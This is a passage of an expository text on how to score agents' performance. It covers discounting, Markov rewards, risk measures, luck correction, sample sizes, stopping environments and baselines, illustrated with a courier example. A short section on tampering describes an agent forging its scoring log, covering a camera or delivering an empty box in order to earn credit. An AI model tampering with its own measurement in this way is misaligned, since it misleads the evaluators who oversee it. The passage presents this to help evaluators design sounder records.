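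Evaluators usually discount goals with separate steps by multiplying the value by a fixed factor γ for every step of delay. If each step's value lies between 0 and 1, the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on keep the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the weight, and everything after step 1,000 carries less than 0.00005 of it. An evaluator who uses discounting only to make a sum converge therefore also gives the agent's distant future almost no weight.

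A fixed discount factor also treats delays of the same length alike, even when some matter more than others. If a customer is asleep from midnight to six, a parcel that arrives at five is as good as one that arrives at one, but the same four-hour delay in the afternoon is annoying. Bowling and colleagues follow earlier work in letting γ depend on what happens at each step, from 1 (the delay doesn't matter) to 0 (nothing afterwards counts). If the evaluator cares only about a definite period, it is simpler to end the trajectory when that period ends and use no discounting.

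### When waiting is always better

A goal can meet all the conditions so far and still have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent can either wait or act at each step. Its only reward is 1 − 1/t, which it gets the first time it acts, at step t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, for example, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Whatever step the agent plans to act on, it would earn more by waiting one step longer, but if it always waits, it earns 0.

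Every policy here has a well-defined score between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can still measure and compare agents. However, there is no highest score, because policies can score arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This complicates measuring how far an agent falls short of the best.

This happens because the goal isn't continuous. A goal function is continuous if two histories that agree for long enough always have nearly the same score. If one agent waits forever and another waits a million steps and then acts, their histories agree for a million steps, but the first agent scores 0 and the second scores almost 1, and the gap grows if the second agent waits longer.

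*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states that a best policy always exists if the utility function over histories is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. To see roughly why, suppose we have an endless list of deterministic policies, each better than the last. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list must share one. We can keep those and drop the rest, then do the same for every situation that could arise at the second step, and so on. This gives us a policy that agrees with policies far down the list for as many steps as we like. If the utility function is continuous, this policy's score must be the limit of the scores on the list.

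In the waiting example, the list is "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on, and the process picks out the policy "never act".

Discounting restores continuity because it limits how much the distant future can change the total. If we multiply the reward by 0.9 for every step, acting is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so step 4 is now the best time to act. A deadline would also work. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent should act on the last one.

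Continuity guarantees that a goal has a best policy, but some discontinuous goals also have one. Suppose G is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. This goal isn't continuous, for the same reason as the waiting goal, but pressing the button straight away is a best policy.

### Whole trajectories and step-by-step rewards

Reinforcement learning mostly uses a narrower kind of goal than a function of whole trajectories. At each step, the agent gets a reward that depends only on its current situation and action, called a Markov reward. Its aim is to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Whether that is true depends a great deal on what the reward can be a function of.

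Suppose a courier at a door can ring the bell or wait at each of two steps, and should ring exactly once. Like the coin-game goal of making two guesses differ, this goal is easy to score from the whole trajectory but not by adding separate values for each step. If nothing about the door shows whether the bell has already rung, a Markov reward that favours ringing makes it best to ring twice, and one that favours waiting makes it best never to ring. If ringing and waiting earn the same reward, all four trajectories tie.

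Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this problem in general for three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are combinations of task and environment that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but may choose which.

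These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Even when each of several environments has a suitable reward, a single reward that works in all of them may not exist.

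Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal must satisfy for Markov rewards to be enough. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory, a utility function u over histories represents them. The change in u at each step can then serve as the reward. In the doorbell example, the reward is 1 for the first ring and −1 for the second, so the total is always correct. But this reward depends on the history, and in general, calculating it requires remembering everything that has happened.

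Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures can scale the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, but cannot reverse it. The doorbell goal violates this axiom. With one step left and no ring yet, ringing is better than waiting, but putting an earlier ring in front of both makes waiting better.

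Giving the agent a memory often solves the problem. For the doorbell, adding whether the bell has rung to the courier's situation is enough. A reward machine does this more generally. It is a small automaton that tracks the parts of the history that affect the reward, and as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains, adding its state to the agent's observations makes the problem Markovian again. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses the example of an office robot that must do several tasks in a fixed order.

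Some goals need more memory than any finite automaton has. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) includes a task in which the agent must do one thing n times and then another exactly n times. If n can be any number, the agent needs a counter with no upper limit. The architecture maximises the expected score of the whole trajectory, which has the same form as E[G(h)], except that the score may exceed 1. One scoring rule for the counting task gives a score of n, which is bounded only because each run has a fixed length.

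Markov rewards remain popular because they are convenient. As Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, these rewards suit dynamic programming, a method that finds good behaviour by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. An evaluator who only scores finished runs doesn't need this convenience.

Even a G that scores whole trajectories can't capture every goal. If two policies differ only in a situation that never arises, they produce the same trajectories, so no G can distinguish them. G also can't express a limit on an average across runs. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping complaints to an average of 0.5 per day. A fast day brings ten deliveries and one complaint, and a slow day brings five deliveries and no complaints. Always working fast breaks the limit, so always working slowly is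 better. Tossing a fair coin each morning to choose the pace is better still, because it averages 7.5 deliveries and 0.5 complaints. But for any G that scores single days, the coin-tosser's average score is halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits of this kind can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

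### Tampering

If a courier forges the logbook used for scoring, the expected score is still mathematically well defined, but it measures skill at forgery rather than delivery.

The danger is greatest when a goal depends only on the agent's perceptions, as in the delusion-box thought experiment. De Blanc's 2009 theorem assumes a utility function of this kind, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the work. It is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves.

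Bowling and colleagues describe a safer arrangement for goals that belong to an agent's designer. The designer's preferences are about a separate stream of observations, which may include things the agent never observes. For the courier, this stream might come from a camera at the customer's door. The courier could still cover the camera or deliver an empty box, so the evaluator should look for pairs of runs that produce the same record even though the parcel arrived in only one of them. If the courier can bring about the run without the parcel, the evaluator needs a better record.

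How good the record must be depends on what the agent can do. A wall thermometer is good enough for scoring an ordinary thermostat, which can only switch the heating on and off, but not for scoring a person who can raise the reading by holding a match under the thermometer.

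## How does the measure deal with chance?

During a run, the agent may choose its actions at random, and the environment may respond differently to the same action. The goal-specific score averages over both sources of chance in the same way.

### Multiplying along a tree

The product formula for a trajectory's probability is easiest to use if we draw the possible trajectories as a tree, with a fork wherever the agent picks an action or the environment responds. Each trajectory is a path from the root to a leaf, and we multiply the probabilities of the branches along it.

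The courier who tosses a fair coin to choose the road takes each road with probability 0.5. The short road leads to delivery after one hour with probability 0.7 and to no delivery with probability 0.3, while the long road always leads to delivery after two hours. The three paths therefore have probabilities 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which add up to 1. The courier's score on Goal 2 is 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, as before.

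Suppose the courier has another parcel the next day. If the first parcel arrived, the courier takes the same road again, and otherwise switches roads. The short road works with probability 0.7 each day, whatever happened the day before. G is the average of the two days' marks on Goal 2.

| First day | Second day | Probability | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, delivered | Short, delivered | 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.245 | 1 |
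| Short, delivered | Short, not delivered | 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.105 | 0.5 |
| Short, not delivered | Long, delivered | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Long, delivered | Long, delivered | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.6 |

The score is 0.6425, slightly lower than the score for tossing a coin on both days. A failure on the short road is only bad luck here, but the courier reacts by switching to the road with the lower average. Switching would be a good idea if closures lasted for several days.

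The probabilities at a fork can depend on everything earlier on the path, but not on anything later. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes this a formal condition on environments by requiring that what the agent observes now not depend on its future actions.

The probability of a run is a product of factors, some from the policy and the rest from the environment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes how poker researchers use this to learn about several possible runs from one recorded game. The same method can estimate one policy's score from another policy's runs. Suppose the coin-tossing courier makes 100 deliveries, and 35 of them go by the short road and take one hour. A run on the short road is twice as likely under "always short", so we count each of these 35 runs double and ignore the long-road runs, which gives "always short" an estimated score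 of 2 × 35/100 = 0.7. The evaluator doesn't need to know how reliable the road is, because the road's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. The method fails if the recorded courier never takes the short road.

Randomness in the policy never raises the best possible score. A courier who takes the short road with probability q scores 0.7q + 0.6(1 − q) on Goal 2, which is highest when q is 1. More generally, if an agent remembers its history, the score of a random policy is a weighted average of the scores of deterministic ones, so at least one deterministic policy scores at least as high.

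Making an agent less random does not necessarily improve it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a coding model called DeepSWE-preview at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each piece of text. The model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1, but 20.4% at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely piece. Doing so is just one of many nearly deterministic policies, and evidently not a very good one.

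### What the average leaves out

On Goal 2, always taking the short road scores 0.7 and always taking the long road scores 0.6, but the score does not show that with the short road, three customers in ten never get their parcel.

The goal function has to reflect any dislike of failed deliveries. An evaluator who values a two-hour delivery at 0.6 treats it as equal to a 60% chance of a one-hour delivery and a 40% chance of no delivery. The short road offers a 70% chance of a one-hour delivery, so it scores higher. An evaluator who would still prefer the certain two-hour delivery should value it at more than 0.7.

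Replacing Goal 2 with its square root leaves the values 0 and 1 unchanged and raises 0.6 to about 0.77. The three results stay in the same order, but the long road now has the higher expected value, 0.77 against 0.70. The spacing of the values therefore affects how the measure treats risk, even if the evaluator only meant to describe how good each result is. A goal function that rises more and more slowly as results improve favours safe policies, and one that rises faster and faster favours gambles. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, does not change the ranking of policies.

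Some philosophers and economists think that one set of numbers shouldn't have to represent both how much an agent values outcomes and its attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but dislikes gambling. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two, and expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by assigning less value to the second cup than to the first.

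Some common preferences don't fit any set of values. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If u is the value of each outcome and winning nothing has value 0, the first preference requires 0.1 × u($5m) to be more than 0.11 × u($1m), while the second requires it to be less.

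One alternative is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which gives less weight to improvements that happen only in the luckier cases. It is calculated by starting with the value of the worst result and adding each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², always taking the short road is worth 0 + 0.7² × 1 = 0.49, and always taking the long road is still worth 0.6. The long road is now worth more, although the value of a two-hour delivery hasn't changed. Critics object that people who follow such rules may make plans they later want to abandon, and may turn down free information.

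### The median, quantiles and the worst case

An evaluator can also summarise the marks with a statistic other than the average, such as the median or another quantile. The median is the middle mark, with half of the probability on either side. Other quantiles split the probability at a different fraction, so an agent scores at or below its 25% quantile on about a quarter of its runs.

| Summary of marks on Goal 2 | Always short | Always long |
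| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |
| 25% quantile | 0 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.6 |

Taking square roots changes every 0.6 in this table to 0.77, but the ranking reverses only in the first row. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that quantiles use only the order of the outcomes. They suit goals such as school grades, where a B is better than a C but nobody can say by how much. The choice of quantile then expresses the attitude to risk. A lower quantile means more caution, and the two extremes are the worst case and the best case.

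The drawback is that quantiles ignore a lot of information. For example, if a goal can only be passed or failed, a chess program's median result is a pass whether it wins 51% of its games or all of them, and a fail whether it wins 49% or none.

Quantiles are also harder than averages to calculate on a tree of chance events. We can calculate an average by starting at the tips, replacing each fork with its average and working back to the root, but the same method can give the wrong median. Suppose a courier's van starts with probability 0.6 and, if it starts, the parcel arrives with probability 0.6. If arrival scores 1 and failure scores 0, working backwards with medians gives 1, because success is more likely than failure at each fork. But the parcel arrives only 36% of the time, so the true median is 0. Economists have nevertheless built theories of long-term planning around quantiles. *Dynamic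 economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) does so for decision-makers who care about a quantile of their future utility.

Scoring by the worst case is more extreme because it ignores probabilities altogether. A courier who loses one parcel in a million scores 0, the same as one who loses them all. Rostek notes that people who judged everything by its worst case would never drive or invest.

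The average is useful because it predicts totals. Over 1,000 independent deliveries, the short-road courier's average mark will almost certainly be between 0.65 and 0.75. A firm that only wants a high total can ignore the variation between runs, but that variation matters to a customer with one urgent parcel.

### Separating luck from skill

The score measures a policy, but a mark measures only a single run, which can be lucky. A courier who takes the short road on a lucky day gets a mark of 1, which is higher than the policy's score. In games with a lot of chance, luck can outweigh skill for a very long time. Burch and colleagues mention a match in which the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Professionals consider that margin huge, but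 the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Playing more hands is expensive if humans are involved, so poker researchers try to subtract the luck instead. Before the match, they choose a function that guesses how good each chance event is for the player. They then correct each result:

corrected mark = actual mark − guess for the event that happened + average guess over all possible events

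Suppose the evaluator knows that the short road is open 70% of the time and guesses that an open road is worth 1 and a closed road 0. The average guess is 0.7. A successful run gets 1 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.7 and a failed run gets 0 − 0 + 0.7 = 0.7, so luck no longer affects the score.

A less accurate guess still helps. If the evaluator guesses 0.5 for an open road, the average guess is 0.35, and the corrected marks are 0.85 for a success and 0.35 for a failure. These marks are half as far apart as the original ones, and they still give the correct average, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7. The correction never changes the expected score, because it always averages zero.

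The courier example doesn't need this correction, because anyone who knows how often the road is open can calculate the score directly. That isn't possible in poker, where the odds of each card are public but nobody knows exactly how the opponents will play. AIVAT, a method introduced by Burch and colleagues, also corrects for a player's own random choices if the player's strategy is known. It can cut the number of hands needed to estimate the player's score by a factor of more than ten.

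Pluribus, a program that played six-handed poker against five professionals, lost money overall. But its results, once corrected for luck, showed that it was superhuman (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

Kim and Sandholm also showed how to misuse the method. Using the published hands from that experiment, they fitted the guesses to the data so that the corrected marks varied as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win about two big blinds per hand, roughly twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate. They cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting the guesses to a different target, Kim and Sandholm could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that a player had won, or that the same player had lost. The evaluator must therefore fix the guesses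 before seeing the results.

### How many runs are enough?

For most agents, nobody can list every possible trajectory and its probability, so the evaluator has to run the agent several times and average the scores. A single run can be misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

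An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives a safe number of runs. If the marks lie between 0 and 1 and the n runs are independent, then

P(|average mark − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

To keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.05 and need the right-hand side to be at most 0.05, which takes 738 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, or nearly 3,000.

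Hoeffding's inequality requires the bounds on G but no knowledge of the agent or the environment. It is conservative, so it tends to overestimate the number of runs needed. For a pass/fail goal with a true score near 0.7, about 320 runs would usually be enough.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If a courier makes 738 deliveries during one long road closure, they count as little more than one trial of the road conditions. Similarly, testing one trained program 738 times gives a good estimate of that program's score but little evidence about the learning method, because another training run might have produced a much better or worse program.

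Researchers who use reinforcement learning to train neural networks (deep reinforcement learning) long used far fewer runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that three to ten training runs were usual. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari video games, then drew small samples from the results to see how much the conclusions varied. On this benchmark, researchers needed about 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score across games precisely. One published comparison had probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order.

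Some earlier papers had also reported an algorithm's best result during training instead of its final performance, which accounted for much of their apparent progress. Reporting only the best result makes an agent look better than it is. For example, if the short-road courier makes five deliveries and reports only the best, the result is 1 with probability 0.998.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible scores and averaging only the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. This average is sensible for comparing algorithms across many games, but it doesn't estimate a goal-specific score. If 30 of 100 short-road runs fail, the middle half contains 5 failures and 45 successes, so it averages 0.9, while all 100 runs average 0.7.

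Small samples are still common. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, and each combination attempted every problem ten times. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they counted. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one attempt per problem.

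Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because small differences in rounding and in how the computer groups its work can still change the output. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (pieces of text). Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", and only the second solved the problem.

An evaluator typically needs to run each agent through the 500 problems about nine times to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of two points. Detecting an improvement of one point takes 36 passes. These numbers are much lower than 738 because the score from each pass is already an average of 500 marks.

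Newer papers report similar results. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines the winning margins that nine papers reported for their methods of automatically improving agents. The median margin was 3.4 points, which takes 5 to 23 independent runs per method to detect, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point gap takes 33 to 181 runs per method. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling apart coding agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each when only one task is repeated.

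Evaluators can also use repeated runs to measure how reliable an agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance on every attempt, the model would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% every time. So the outcome depends on luck for only some of the problems, and the model solves the others almost always or almost never.

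Running an agent more times makes the estimate of its average performance more precise, but doesn't make the agent more consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often confuse the precision of the estimate with the consistency of the agent. They trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed completely, but the range usually reported, the average plus or minus one standard deviation, lay above the scores of the failed runs.

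The short-road courier has the same problem. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the summary runs from 0.24 to 1.16. This range leaves out the 30% of runs that score 0 and includes impossible scores. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles as a share of the possible range. That distance is 100% for the short road and 0% for the long one.

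### Runs that may stop

Some environments can end a run early, for example by destroying the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, describes a "perilous" environment with two actions, 1 and 2. The reward for an action equals its number, but each time the agent chooses action 2, the run has a 1/2 chance of stopping before the agent gets the reward. A reward at step t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its value.

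A cautious agent that always chooses 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A greedy agent that always chooses 2 would get twice as much if it survived, but it has only a 1/2ᵗ chance of reaching the reward at step t. Its expected total is

2 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 2/3

If we halve these totals to fit the scale from 0 to 1, the cautious agent scores 1/2 and the greedy agent 1/3.

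This calculation assumes that a stopped run keeps the rewards it has already earned and gets nothing more, so the choice of zero point for the rewards can change how agents rank. If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 2 gives 0 and action 1 gives −1. The greedy agent then gets 0 whether or not the run stops, and the cautious agent gets −1. The ranking reverses because 2 is subtracted more times in a longer run. Leike and Hutter therefore allow evaluators to shift rewards freely only if the probabilities of continuing always add up to 1. A goal function that marks whole trajectories, including stopped ones, avoids the problem because adding a constant to G changes every run's mark by the same amount.

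### When the missing probability means ignorance

In the perilous environment, the probabilities of the possible observations after action 2 add up to only 1/2. We have read the missing 1/2 as the chance that the run ends, but it could also mean that the model of the environment makes no prediction in those cases.

The second reading matters for agents such as AIXI, whose universal prior gives some probability to programs that get stuck and never produce another observation. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. A program that gets stuck isn't necessarily predicting the agent's death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it usually is.

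If the missing probability stands for ignorance, many complete sets of probabilities are compatible with what we know. Each of these completions gives the policy an expected value, and a pessimistic evaluator can use the lowest one. For environments of this kind, the lowest value equals the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a goal function between 0 and 1, the integral is

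∮ G dν = ∫ ν(G ≥ b) db

with b running from 0 to 1. Here ν(G ≥ b) is the probability of scoring at least b that is guaranteed under every completion.

Suppose a courier tries a third road. The evaluator knows only that the parcel has at least a 0.5 chance of arriving in one hour and at least a 0.8 chance of arriving within two. On Goal 2, the courier therefore has at least a 0.8 chance of a mark of 0.6 or more, and at least a 0.5 chance of a mark of 1. The Choquet integral is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68. An ordinary average gives the same answer if the true probabilities are the worst that these bounds allow: 0.5 for one hour, 0.3 for two hours and 0.2 for never.

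People often behave as if they reason this way. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both choices, but comparing worst cases does, because the guaranteed chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

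In the perilous environment, the least favourable completion depends on which rewards are possible. The only rewards there are 1 and 2, so even in the least favourable completion the agent gets 1 at every step, for a total of at least 1. The greedy agent gets an extra 1 for each step at which the known probabilities guarantee a reward of 2, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Its Choquet value is therefore 4/3, and it now beats the cautious agent. If a reward of 0 were possible, the least favourable completion would be to get 0 for ever, and the greedy agent's value would be 2/3, as if the run had stopped.

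There are at least two other ways to treat the missing probability. An older definition of AIXI's value, which Leike and Hutter discuss, counts rewards only in runs that never stop. Solomonoff normalisation scales up the remaining probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Cautious agent | Greedy agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run stops and keeps its earlier rewards | 1 | 2/3 |
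| Only runs that never stop count | 1 | 0 |
| The least favourable completion, with rewards of 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Remaining probabilities scaled up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance by itself is no reason for pessimism, so the mathematics does not require the Choquet integral. An evaluator who knows why runs stop does not need it. For example, if a courier's van can break down for good, the evaluator can include the breakdown as another trajectory and assign it a value.

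## When can scores on different goals be compared?

Keeping every goal function between 0 and 1 doesn't make a score of 0.9 mean the same thing on every goal. A spam filter that lets every message through scores 0.9 for correct sorting if a tenth of the mail is spam. In the coin game, nobody can expect to score more than 0.5 for correct guesses, because the most likely result, one head, comes up only half the time. So a filter that does nothing scores higher than the best possible player can expect to in the coin game.

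Scores are partly arbitrary even within a single goal. As with a utility function, multiplying a goal function by a positive number or adding a constant changes the scores but not the ranking of policies. Suppose an evaluator changes Goal 1 so that a failed delivery gets 0.9 instead of 0. Always taking the short road now scores 0.97 instead of 0.7, while always taking the long road still scores 1.

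This matters only when somebody combines the goals. On the original numbers, the short-road courier averages 0.70 over Goals 1 and 2, and the long-road courier averages 0.80. With the new version of Goal 1, the short-road courier leads by 0.835 to 0.80. The order changes because the new version compresses Goal 1's scores into a tenth of their old range, which cuts the goal's weight in the average to a tenth of what it was.

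Such changes preserve only the ratios of differences between scores. On any version of Goal 2, for example, a two-hour delivery is 60% of the way from no delivery to a one-hour delivery. A good method of comparison should depend only on ratios like this. Most methods pick two reference points for each goal, call one 0 and the other 1, and measure every agent against them, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. These methods differ in which points they use.

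### The attainable range

One choice is the lowest and highest scores that any permitted policy can reach:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If couriers can't see whether the short road is open, their scores run from 0.7 to 1 on Goal 1 and from 0.6 to 0.7 on Goal 2. We rescale each score by subtracting the lowest score in its range and dividing by the width of the range. Always taking the long road then gets 1 on Goal 1 and 0 on Goal 2, and always taking the short road gets the reverse. Multiplying a goal function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the rescaled scores, because the multiplier cancels in the division and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

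The difficulty is deciding which policies to permit. Suppose some couriers can see whether the short road is open before they choose. The best of them at Goal 2 takes the short road when it is open and the long road otherwise, for a score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The worst does the opposite and scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. Against this wider range, always taking the short road drops from 1 to 0.61 on Goal 2 and always taking the long road rises from 0 to 0.39, although neither courier has changed. (The range for Goal 1 is still 0.7 to 1, because both roads deliver the parcel when the short one is open.)

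The worst policies allowed affect the scores as much as the best ones. If couriers who can't see the road may also leave the parcel at home, the lowest raw score on both goals falls to 0, and the rescaled score for always taking the long road rises from 0 to 0.86 on Goal 2.

A narrow range also magnifies errors. The range of 0.6 to 0.7 is a tenth as wide as the full scale, so an error of 0.05 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.5 in the normalised one. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the normalised error within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes nearly 74,000 runs, instead of the 738 needed for the full scale, even if the evaluator knows the range exactly. If every policy gets the same score, the formula divides by zero.

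For many goals, nobody knows the highest attainable score. Evaluators can instead compare agents with the best one known so far, but then every other agent's score falls when somebody builds a better one. Measures of general intelligence that compare agents with the highest attainable score on many goals have the same problem.

### A random baseline

An agent that acts at random is much easier to find than a perfect one. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe used this in a 2010 proposal for a universal intelligence test. They call an environment balanced if its rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent can expect 0. If rewards can't be negative, as in Legg and Hutter's framework, even a random agent collects some reward in most environments. In a balanced environment, the sign of an agent's score shows whether it did better or worse than chance.

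Balancing fixes the zero point but not the size of the unit. The best possible score might be 1 in one balanced environment and 0.01 in another, so a perfect agent in the second would look almost random. An evaluator can fix the unit too by using

normalised score = (score − random) / (highest − random)

In the parcel example, the random agent is the courier who tosses a coin, and it gets 0.85 on Goal 1 and 0.65 on Goal 2. If nobody can see the road, always taking the long road gets 1 on Goal 1 and −1 on Goal 2, while always taking the short road gets −1 on Goal 1 and 1 on Goal 2. Both strategies average 0 across the two goals.

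But "at random" depends on how someone lists the actions. Suppose the long road has two entrances and the courier's map shows them as separate options. A random courier now takes the long road two-thirds of the time and scores 0.9 on Goal 1 and about 0.63 on Goal 2. The averages were tied before, but listing the entrances separately changes them to 0.25 for always taking the long road and −0.5 for always taking the short one.

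Acting at random can also be much worse than doing nothing. In the comments on the essay *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, points out that random signals make a car jerk around and hit things, while a car with no ability just sits there. A reader defends the random baseline because it separates intelligence from physical power. If we randomise only the signals that leave the brain, a paralysed person doesn't score lower for failing to move an arm that no signal could have moved.

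Another reader suggests dividing an agent's lead over the random average by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of all its options. This works on any scale and doesn't require searching for the best policy beyond the listed options. However, if there are only two options and they carry equal weight, the better one always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however large or small the difference between them.

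### A human baseline

In the 2010s, researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games usually replaced the highest attainable score with a human player's:

normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

A program that plays as well as the human gets a normalised score of 1, and a better one gets more. Scores can become very large on games at which people barely beat chance. If random play earns 900 points and a person earns 1,000, a program that earns 3,000 gets a normalised score of 21. That one game can outweigh twenty others at which the program does no better than chance, which is a good reason to report the median score as well as the average.

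A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, compares the number of actions instead of the number of points. It consists of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim for themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each level that an AI system completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so an AI that completes only the first four of five levels can get at most 10/15 of the maximum score for that game. The final score is the average over all games.

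Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions is a choice, and it can change which AI scores higher. For example, a human might need 10 actions for each of two single-level games. One AI might need 10 actions for the first game and 40 for the second, while another needs 16 for each. Both AIs average 0.625 without squaring, but with it the uneven AI averages 0.53 and the steady one 0.39.

The other choice is which human to use as the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best player. But on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a player's luck could matter more than their reasoning. The baseline is now the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level (the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of players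 completed it).

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that a few very efficient levels can make up for a slow one. Suppose an AI beats the human easily on the first four of five levels and gets 0.8 on the last. Its game score would have been 0.93 under the old maximum and is capped at 1 under the new one.

The median leaves out everyone who got stuck. In one public game, only 2 of the 14 players finished every level, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two.

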